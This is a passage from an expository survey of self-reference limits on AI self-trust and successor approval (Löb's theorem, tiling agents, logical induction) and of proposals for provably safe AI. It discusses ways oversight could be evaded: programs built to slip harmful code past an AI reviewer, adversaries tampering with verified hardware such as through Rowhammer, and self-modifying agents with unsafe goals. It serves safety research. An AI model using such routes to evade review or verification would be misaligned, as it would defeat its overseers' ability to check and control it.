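Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of the theorem for a fixed limit of *T* steps, so the theorem does not depend on programs that might run for ever. Their program runs A on the question of whether the program itself will fail to halt within *T* steps. It stops if A outputs "yes" and otherwise loops for ever. It can therefore halt within the limit only if A's "yes" was wrong. If A is accurate, this never happens, so the program does not halt within *T* steps. A can correctly output "yes" only if it takes so long that the program has no time left to stop. If A runs for much less than *T* steps, it must output "don't know".

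With a limit of a trillion steps, people who trust A can settle the question in a few lines, while A needs nearly a trillion steps. People who don't trust A could still settle it by running the program for a trillion steps, so trust saves work here, provided that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan translate the result into a question about networks. The network has a point for each state of the program and an arrow for each step, and the question is whether the arrows lead from the starting point to a point where the program halts. A similar translation without the time limit gives a planning problem, in which the AI must find a series of moves to a goal or prove that none exists.

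Another version of the theorem relaxes the requirement that the AI is never wrong. A must always produce an output, but the output may vary at random. A must also be *calibrated*, which means that if it sometimes answers "halts", the frequency of that answer must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts, and a similar rule applies to "does not halt". The new program asks A many times whether the program will halt, estimates whether A answers "halts" more than half the time, and does the opposite.

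| How often A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts |
|---|---|
| 80% | At most 1% |
| 50% | At most 10%, because the estimate rarely comes to a result |
| 30% | At least 99% |
| Never | At least 99% |

The first three rows break the rule, as would any other frequency above zero. A calibrated A therefore never answers "halts", even though the program will almost certainly halt. Panigrahy and Sharan say that A must always abstain, but their definition also allows it to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

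This requirement is stricter than calibration in the usual sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, even if she is badly wrong about one day. Similarly, an AI that was calibrated on average over a million programs could give a bad answer about one of them and remain well calibrated. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be calibrated on every program separately, so a single program designed to defeat it is enough for the proof.

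Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern worst cases, and that an accurate, trusted AI could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that once AI systems are general-purpose, programs that query the AI about themselves may not be far-fetched. An AI that reviews code could well receive a program that calls the same AI. But the proof also needs the program to do the opposite of whatever the AI concludes, and few developers would have a reason to write such a program unless they were trying to get harmful code past the review.

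## Agents that act only on what they can prove

Panigrahy and Sharan's AI goes wrong if it assumes its own accuracy. A cautious designer might therefore prefer an agent that acts only when it has proved in some formal system T that the action is good. If T is sound, the agent never acts on a falsehood.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have studied agents of this kind because problems of self-reference are easier to see in simple agents with exact definitions. They found that such an agent can turn down ten dollars to take five, and that it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Both results follow from Löb's theorem. According to the LessWrong page *Löb's theorem*, this work was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016.

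### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let T be a system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write □p for "T proves p", and a → b for "if a, then b". The logician Leon Henkin had asked about statements that assert their own provability, and in 1955 Martin Löb answered with a general theorem:

*If T proves □p → p, then T proves p.*

The statement □p → p means that if a system T proves p, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □p → p only if it also proves p. T therefore can't prove □p → p when it can't settle p, though one might expect a good system to do so.

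The proof uses three facts about T:

- *Checking*: if T proves a, then T also proves □a, because it can check the proof.
- *Combining*: T proves that if □(a → b) and □a, then □b.
- *Checking within T*: T proves □a → □□a.

It also uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's method, that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then p". T can prove that L is equivalent to □L → p. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation in numbered steps, which run essentially as follows:

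1. Assume that T proves □p → p.
2. T proves L → (□L → p), by the construction of L.
3. T proves □L → □(□L → p), by checking step 2 and combining.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □p), by combining again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by checking within T.
6. T proves □L → □p, from steps 4 and 5.
7. T proves □L → p, from step 6 and the assumption.
8. T proves L, because L is equivalent to the statement in step 7.
9. T proves □L, by checking step 8.
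10. T proves p, from steps 7 and 9.

If T is sound, □p → p is true for every p. Löb's theorem only limits which of these implications T can prove, so it is no reason to think T's proofs are unreliable. When p is "0 = 1", the theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

Ahrenbach shows that the same derivation works for belief. Suppose an idealised agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, believes that it has each of those beliefs, and can consider self-referential sentences. If it also believes, for every statement, that the statement is true if the agent believes it, then it believes everything, including contradictions. Kraus and Lehmann's established logic of knowledge and belief has this consequence once it allows self-reference. Logics of knowledge have the same problem if they include the KK principle, because they already assume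 that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach proposes weakening the axioms. The problem is less of a risk for real people, because they miss many consequences of their beliefs and usually expect some of those beliefs to be wrong.

Limiting a program's search to proofs up to some length doesn't remove the problem. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited searches in 2019, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to two copies of a program that can read each other's code. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Both searches succeed if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each copy's behaviour depends on the other's. A proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate, and the system can prove this, so by the theorem a proof that they cooperate exists. Here a self-fulfilling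 proof does some good, but such proofs can also do harm.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the agent and its surroundings as two short programs that know each other's code:

```
def agent():
    search for a proof of a statement of the form
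        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

def universe():
    return agent()
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. In this universe, the agent's payoff equals the amount it takes. The agent takes 10 unless it proves that taking 5 gives a higher payoff, and at first sight no such proof could exist.

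Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". T can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent then finds a proof in which the five pays more, so it takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. In logic, "if a, then b" is false only when a is true and b is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
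5. Therefore, if there is such a proof of P, then P is true.

T proves □P → P, where □ covers only proofs the agent can find. T therefore proves P, by the limited-search version of Löb's theorem. An agent that searches for long enough finds this proof and takes the five dollars.

| Statement | True or false? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes 5, it gets 5 | True | It takes 5 and gets 5 |
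| If the agent takes 10, it gets 0 | True | It does not take 10 |
| If the agent takes 10, it gets 10 | True | It does not take 10, and the universe pays what the agent takes |
| If the agent had taken 10, it would have got 0 | False | The universe would have paid 10 |

The second and third statements don't conflict, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take 10. Everything the agent has proved is true, and its proofs contain no errors. It still gets five dollars less than it could have, because it mistakenly treats the second statement as if it were the fourth, which is about what *would* have happened.

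Thinking for longer doesn't help. An agent with a short time limit may give up and take the ten by default, while one with more time finds the misleading proof. An agent that takes the five also never sees what the ten would have paid.

The right choice is obvious to the designer, who can imagine putting a different agent into the same universe and seeing what it gets. The agent can't do this so easily, because its output is a fixed consequence of code it knows. People can still choose correctly in this situation. For example, a woman who knows that she will take the ten might think, "I'd only take the five if I had gone blind", but she still takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something researchers don't yet understand.

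### Repairs and their costs

The agent could try short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each bill. This works here because the universe's code allows a very short proof that each bill pays its face value. But if someone replaces that code with an equivalent but more complicated program, that proof gets longer, while the misleading one hardly changes because it doesn't depend on the added details. The agent may then find the misleading proof first.

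Another idea is to make the agent uncertain whether its hardware will do what its code specifies. But if it is 95% sure that it faces the choice described above, the same argument can still apply within that 95%. Uncertainty can also produce absurd expectations. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane if it did so. If it goes left for this reason even when the right-hand path is better, its reasoning is faulty.

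The agent could learn what its actions lead to by occasionally trying each one at random, at moments it can't predict. It would then find out that taking the ten gets it ten. But random trials show only what happens when an action is unexpected. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A rare, random theft might not stop her from being hired, because the interviewer can't predict it or is willing to overlook it, but a policy of stealing certainly would. If she judged the policy by her random trials, she would wrongly conclude that she could adopt it and still be hired.

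*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a fourth repair, in which the agent immediately takes any bill that it proves it won't take. The universe's code implies that taking the ten pays ten, so a proof that taking it pays zero would also yield a proof that the agent doesn't take it. The agent would then take the ten, and T would have proved a falsehood. A sound T therefore never proves that taking the ten pays zero, provided that the agent searches a little further for proofs that it won't take a bill than for other proofs.

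This rule solves the problem as long as T is sound. If T is unsound, the agent might do something terrible because it had proved in T that it never would. The rule also prevents the agent from proving in advance which bill it will take, which is a drawback if anyone needs a guarantee about its behaviour.

### Approving a successor

An AI that rewrites its own code has to decide whether the new version is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this as a problem about proof in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

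Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose proof because small risks add up over many changes. If an AI rewrites itself a million times, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A proof adds no such risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true. They compare studying these agents to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which shows an understanding of the problem but is far from building a chess computer. They don't claim that a real AI would work like their agents.

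Suppose agent A performs an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster agent B, which would follow the same rule and also use T. By reading B's code, A can prove this:

- B performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe.

Before it builds B, A needs to prove something else:

- B performs an action only if the action is safe.

The missing step is the principle that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe. This has the form □p → p, so by Löb's theorem A can prove it only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including dangerous ones.

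Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require A to approve B on general grounds, without having to know exactly what B will do. They call this the *Vingean principle*. Examining each of B's possible actions in advance would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T with the added axiom that everything T proves is true, and let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. Any further successor has to use something weaker than T. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the problem. Starting at an infinitely high level doesn't solve it either, because every descending series of such levels ends after finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, so it will find fewer actions it is allowed to take.

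None of this makes B dangerous. B's safety depends on what B does, and therefore on whether T's axioms are true, not on what A can prove in the system it uses. An agent that also assigned probabilities could expect B to be safe without being able to prove it.

| Systems used | Is the successor safe? | Can the agent prove it? | Could the agent reasonably expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use T, whose axioms are true | Yes | No | Yes, if it has good reason to think T is sound |
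| The agent uses T₁ and its successor uses T, whose axioms are true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent uses T₁ and its successor uses T, which has a false axiom about the brakes | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes, if it has no evidence of the mistake |

In the first row, A rejects a safe successor because A lacks a proof. In the third row, A has a proof and may build an unsafe successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but regarded them as partial solutions. One uses an endless series of numbered systems, all equally strong. Each system trusts the next one provided that its own number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each system can check this condition for any particular number, so approval can continue forever. But the first system also proves that some number does encode such a proof. If set theory is consistent, as mathematicians believe,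 this is false, so the first system is consistent but unsound. An agent that uses it can approve its successors only by accepting a false mathematical claim.

### An argument about what was missing

People easily mistake this problem for a different one, as happened in an online exchange about the research. A critic with experience of software verification pointed out that programmers often prove things about particular programs, even though no method works for every program. The critic said an AI could likewise require a proof of safety for every change to its code. It would have to reject changes that were safe but not provably safe, but the critic didn't think this would restrict it much.

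A researcher who worked on the problem replied that the work had started from requiring a proof. The critic was assuming that an AI that accepts only changes with proofs of safety will accept only safe changes. The difficulty was in that assumption, not in safe changes that lack proofs. A person can reasonably believe this about an AI that uses a sound system, but the belief relies on the principle that whatever the system proves is true. The AI can't prove this principle in the same system when it judges its successor.

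The critic had also said that an AI shouldn't approve a change merely because its successor would act only on proofs, and that the safety proof would have to do "some actual work". Sometimes it can. For example, if an AI replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, it can prove that both give the same results, so the new version will be no less safe than the old. It doesn't need to prove that its whole system of reasoning is sound. But this works only when the AI can compare the two versions closely. The researcher had in mind a long series of rewrites in which the millionth version uses principles that the first couldn't understand, so the first would need a general reason to trust later ones.

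The critic's other, better objection was that people seem able to predict their own future behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and that nobody had given a realistic example of an AI that the theorem would stop. The researcher agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence for so many changes. The researcher also admitted having only toy examples, because nobody could yet write down a real self-rewriting AI of this kind.

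A commenter suggested designing each version of the agent to act only on proofs in T and to build only successors that follow the same two rules. If T is sound, people outside the system can see that the whole chain of agents is safe, without any agent in it having to prove this. However, no later version could adopt a better system of proof.

### Replacing proof with probability

The obstacle might also disappear if an agent needed only high confidence. Stuart Armstrong examined this in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013), using a framework by Paul Christiano and others in which a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The system can describe its own probabilities only to within a margin of error, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. If it could describe them exactly, it would contradict itself over a sentence that amounts to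 "the system gives this sentence a probability below 30%".

That margin keeps Löb's proof from working with probabilities. The fifth step of the proof requires that if T proves L, T must also prove that it proves L. The probabilistic counterpart is weaker: if the system gives L a probability of at least 99%, it can be almost certain that the probability is above 98.9%, or above 98.99%, but not that it is at least 99%. The last steps of the proof need the exact figure.

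Armstrong also gives a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction such as "0 = 1". The system can prove that its probability for F is below 5%. It can also prove "if my probability for F is at least 90%, then F is true", because it can prove that the first part is false. If Löb's theorem applied to probabilities of this kind, the system could prove F, which it can't do if it is consistent.

This shows that the theorem fails for such systems, but gives them no reason to trust themselves. Like the claim that the ten-dollar bill pays nothing, the statement in the counterexample is true only because its condition is never met. Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems should have no real problem trusting each other to within a tiny margin. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that he didn't prove that any particular agent would approve its successors, and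 adds that no computer could feasibly run the framework he used.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revising those probabilities with further computation. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be practical. The usual test of rational probabilities is that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the reasoner will accept and is certain to lose money on. This is too strict for a reasoner that hasn't yet worked out all the consequences of what it knows, so logical induction requires only that such bets not be easy to find.

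Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor trusts its own later judgements in the following sense. If it assumes that it will give a statement a probability above 90% after more computation, then under that assumption it already gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. This resembles the principle that A couldn't prove about T, but with confidence in place of both proof and truth.

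The guarantee concerns the long run, so it doesn't establish how well an inductor trusts itself at a given moment. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs "can be almost anything". The guarantee also applies only to the same inductor at a later time, while a self-improving AI might replace its method of reasoning altogether. Demski is now studying when one inductor should trust another. In the project he describes for MATS, a research training programme, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents AI progress.

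### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues use a definition of trust in which one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. This definition doesn't involve a proof of safety. The second agent can be the first agent's later self. For example, someone who locks away her credit card before going to a casino doesn't trust her later self in this sense.

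Many agents would want to rewrite themselves. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay gains ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, because paying would now only lose it $10. Knowing this before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. *Updateless decision theory* tells an agent to do what it would have committed to before seeing the coin, so an agent that follows the theory pays without any rewriting.

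Demski and colleagues prove three results about updateless agents, each of which excludes any strict preference for self-modification:

- *The agent chooses its whole policy at once.* Its rewards must depend only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, so modification gains nothing. But the agent never has to trust a separate later decision, because it has already made all its decisions.
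- *The agent chooses one action at a time, and its choices fit together.* If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action in that policy must also look at least as good. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions.
- *The agent chooses one action at a time and reasons about how it will choose later.* This is the most interesting result, and it needs five assumptions.

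The second result needs its assumption because choices that each look best separately can produce a worse result together. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability *q*, pressing red is worth 5*q* and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is above two thirds. Two such presses earn $5 instead of $10, so this agent would have good reason to rewrite itself.

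To illustrate the third result, suppose a household robot considers at noon whether to rewrite its code so that it will lock the door in the evening, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. It has nothing to gain from the rewrite if five conditions hold. First, forcing the choice has the same value as making it freely. Second, a modification changes only one later choice and can't force further modifications. Third, the robot expects its evening choice to be at least as good as the best choice it could force at noon. Fourth, its choices at the two times are compatible. Fifth, it knows that it will choose the action with the highest expected value, though it needn't know which action that will be.

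The robot therefore trusts its later self on general grounds, as the Vingean principle requires. But Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is very strong. The robot must already know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be, like a chess player who knows how good her next move is before she has found it. The limit on modifications is also severe, because replacing an entire program changes far more than one choice.

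*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about the later choice. If the robot underestimates the value of that choice by at most some amount, no modification can look better than leaving things alone by more than that amount. For an agent that learns from repeated experience, the paper proves that the average error shrinks towards zero under certain conditions. The agent can meet these conditions, for example, by committing to try every option again and again.

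Such trials can undermine self-trust. An agent that sometimes acts at random doesn't always choose the best action, so its earlier self might want to remove the randomness. An older essay, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, found that these trials blocked its argument for self-trust. *Tiling Without Omniscience* avoids this problem by making the trials ever rarer, so that the average loss they cause disappears. The result still assumes that each modification changes only one choice, and it doesn't help an agent that decides only once. In *Coherent care*, Demski writes that he is still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem.

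These theorems are about what an agent prefers, given its own beliefs, and they don't require its goals to be good. An updateless agent with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips could meet every condition and have no desire to modify itself. A result of this kind could help to show that an AI that starts out safe will stay safe, but it would be a reason to worry if the AI starts out unsafe. Even a safe agent might be indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, and the theorems don't determine what it would do in that case.

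### Whether Löb's theorem prevents self-trust

*Embedded Agency* says in its introduction that the obstacle makes it "impossible to consistently trust reasoning systems that are more powerful than you". This is correct if trusting a system means proving that everything it proves is true. The theorem doesn't apply if trust means having confidence in the system or not wanting to interfere with it, and in later work Demski himself tries to show how such trust is possible.

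*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on self-improvement, says that Löb's theorem rules out "full certification" of a successor. It proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead, and concludes that self-improvement is limited but possible. But it also says that self-trust fails because a system can't certify its own future reasoning. That conclusion assumes that an AI may trust only what it can certify. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent follows that rule because they designed it to. Löb's theorem gives an AI no reason to reject a successor if the AI relies on tests and experience instead.

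Even a formal agent can still prove many particular things about its successor, as with the sorting routine. It can't prove in T that T is sound, but such a proof would be poor evidence for anyone else, because an inconsistent T would also prove its own soundness. To rely on A or B, an inspector needs reasons from outside T to think that T's axioms are true, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from having them.

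An AI that accepts changes without proof avoids the obstacle, but each change then carries some risk, which is the practical worry behind the research. Ordinary tests may not keep that risk low enough over a long series of changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves, by a separate argument about undecidability, that no automatic check can accept every update that is an improvement and reject all others. The paper also constructs a series of updates in which each version scores higher than the last on a limited test while its true performance gets worse.

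## Proposals for AI systems that are proved safe

People can also prove things about an AI system from outside it, starting from axioms that describe the system and its surroundings. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. A year later, they and fifteen other researchers, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a broader family of methods that they call "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

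### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts:

- *World model*: a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- *Specification*: a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
- *Verifier*: a procedure that establishes, ideally by proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second. According to its world model, it detects anyone who comes within 5 metres and begins to brake a quarter of a second later. The brakes reduce its speed by at least 2 metres per second every second, and nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving.

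In the model's worst case, a person walks straight towards the robot. The robot covers 0.5 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.25 seconds in total. The person covers 2.5 metres in that time. Together they cover 4 of the 5 metres, so the robot stops with a metre to spare. This holds for every route a person might take, because the model limits only people's speed and does not predict where they will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate model of a person would be too complex for anyone to check.

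The proof establishes that if the robot and the warehouse match the model, the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. To apply this conclusion to a particular warehouse, someone also has to show that they do match. On a wet floor, the brakes might reduce the robot's speed by only 0.5 metres per second every second. The robot would need more than four seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it would reach it well before it did. The proof would still be valid, just as the household ledger still proves that the marble is in the basket after Anne has moved it.

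The specification can also be wrong. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit and stays there satisfies this one perfectly.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The weaker world models include machine-learned simulators that nobody understands. Stronger ones include causal models that human experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. A guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power.

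Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the guarantees. Under their plan, a powerful chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification. People would write the specifications with help from AI. An AI could write the programs and the proofs, but never the program that checks the proofs. This checker can be very small. One for ordinary mathematics has 300 lines of code. People could then use programs from an AI they didn't trust, because an invalid proof would fail the check.

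### How one in a billion becomes one in fifty

Real sensors sometimes fail. Suppose the robot has three, each of which misses a person one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three miss the same person one time in a billion. The verifier can then prove that, given the model, the chance of a collision in any one encounter is at most one in a billion.

Now suppose there is a 0.02 probability that the model is wrong about an encounter, because the floor is wet or because dust has blinded all three sensors at once. The proof sets no limit on the harm in these cases, so a cautious calculation has to allow for a collision every time:

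0.98 × 0.000000001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02

The overall upper bound on the risk is one in 50, about 20 million times the figure in the proof. The true risk may be much lower, since the robot often won't hit anyone even on a wet floor. If only one in ten of the model's errors led to a collision, the risk would be about one in 500. That one-in-ten figure would have to come from tests or another argument, because the proof doesn't provide it.

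The table shows which improvements would lower the bound.

| Improvement | Proved limit on harm if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Limit on harm if the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| A stronger proof | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| A model that covers wet floors | 1 in a billion | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
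| A monitor that notices 90% of model errors and stops the robot in time | 1 in a billion | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| The wider model and the monitor | 1 in a billion | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The third row assumes that wet floors account for three quarters of the model's errors. Engineers could stop the proof from depending on a dry floor by limiting the robot to 0.8 metres per second, less than half its original speed. On a wet floor it would then travel 0.84 metres before stopping, while a person walked up to 3.7 metres, for a total of 4.54 metres. The monitor checks during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a more cautious backup if they do not. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar monitor for self-driving cars.

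To bring the overall bound down to two in a billion by improving the model alone, engineers would need a model that is wrong at most once in a billion encounters. Testing could hardly show this, because establishing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials, even if no errors occurred.

The chance of a model error also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 98% for 200 steps and 37% for 10,000.

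They offer the formula as evidence that a guarantee can take doubts about the model into account. It can, but someone has to supply ε. If engineers believe their model is wrong 2% of the time and it is really wrong 10% of the time, they will calculate correctly and still get a bound that is much too low. As with the off-switch theorem, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the beliefs put into it.

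### Whether a missing proof reveals a flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people can be highly confident of safety. Their central argument for requiring proof relies on Gödel's *completeness* theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, any claim that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have only finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AI might find.

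This argument holds for a sealed computer whose description determines everything it does. A search through all its states would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But the argument does not hold for a machine whose surroundings are only partly described by the axioms. Suppose the robot's world model doesn't specify how well the brakes work. The axioms then allow for a floor covered in ice, so there is no proof that the robot stops in time. The real floor may be dry, and the robot may never touch anyone. The theorem guarantees only that some situation *consistent with the axioms* leads to a collision, not that a collision can happen in the actual warehouse.

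The argument is more persuasive when there is an adversary. Someone who wants the robot to hit people can pour water on the floor, so a defender has to worry about circumstances that would rarely arise by accident. Tegmark and Omohundro have this kind of threat in mind. They also warn that an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, but they point out that even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem. An adversary might still tamper with the evidence that the model matches the world.

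### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to machines in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that the software would keep working if a transistor was faulty. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If proofs had prevented every software failure, about 40% of missions would still have failed.

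Omohundro answered in the discussion below the essay. He pointed out that engineers already have precise models of their materials, know where those models apply, and use them to build bridges that stand for centuries. An AI could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows all the engineers' rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

Another commenter objected that these rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that an engineer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why a higher standard was necessary. "The design follows the rules" and "the bridge will stand" are separate claims. The good record of existing bridges is evidence that a design that follows the rules will stand,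 but only when the designer is trying to build a safe bridge.

Dickson also objects that even a perfect theory of physics predicts nothing without data on the starting conditions. He argues that to prove a new virus harmless, people would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022 an advanced simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic. They propose to infer the missing facts from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

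Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. For example, the energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, so people can prove a limit on how far the weight will travel without calculating its path. Another commenter doubted that such shortcuts exist for a system as complex as a neural network. Omohundro accepted that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought that people could still prove that it stays within limits.

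His second reply is to prove something easier. A machine that makes DNA could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority that has approved it. Engineers would then only have to prove something about the machine, not about human biology.

This is a good answer, but it defends a narrower claim than the one Dickson attacked. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined design software that would produce only sequences "provably safe for humans". With signatures, the authority judges whether the DNA is harmless, and no proof shows that its judgement is correct. Laboratories already rely on committees for such decisions, so a machine that made those decisions impossible to evade would still be an improvement.

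Dickson also questions how strong the guarantees would be. He considers an estimate that a machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. A commenter replied that the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for a small probability of harm. So does the plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dickson answered that the probability would have to be very close to zero where an adversary will exploit any weakness. He also suspects that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would require almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100%.

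The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described his goal as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics. Omohundro wrote in the discussion that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures", and that the aim is to limit how likely they are and how much damage they do.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can check a proof about a machine without knowing whether the machine they received matches the one in the proof. Theirs might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. A user of a chatbot on a remote server has no machine to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. The buyer would then depend on a model that covers every way to tamper with the hardware.

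According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have already exploited this kind of gap, using physical weaknesses in hardware to break into formally verified systems. In some memory chips, a program can flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, an attack known as Rowhammer. Omohundro regards Rowhammer as a reason to extend the proofs down to the electrical behaviour of the chips. The proofs would then no longer rely on the false assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but they would rely on more detailed assumptions about electronics.

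### Bugs in verified software

Formally verified software can still fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate work across several computers and come with proofs of correctness. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

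| Where the bugs were | Number | Equivalent for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 | The floor is wet |
| Specification | 3 | The robot blocks the fire exit |
| Verification tools | 2 | The verifier accepts a faulty proof |
| Verified protocols | 0 | The calculation of the stopping distance is wrong |

The proofs were effective for the protocols themselves, in which the researchers found no errors. Most of the bugs arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the surrounding code. The proportions may not apply elsewhere, since these were three research prototypes and the count includes only the bugs that the researchers found.

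### A dispute over self-driving cars

The LessWrong essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* offers a concrete test of the approach. It starts with a verified operating-system kernel, adds sensors with known failure rates, and then adds Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal definition of how a car must drive to avoid causing accidents. A neural network could do the driving, while a simpler, verified program would block any action that broke the rules.

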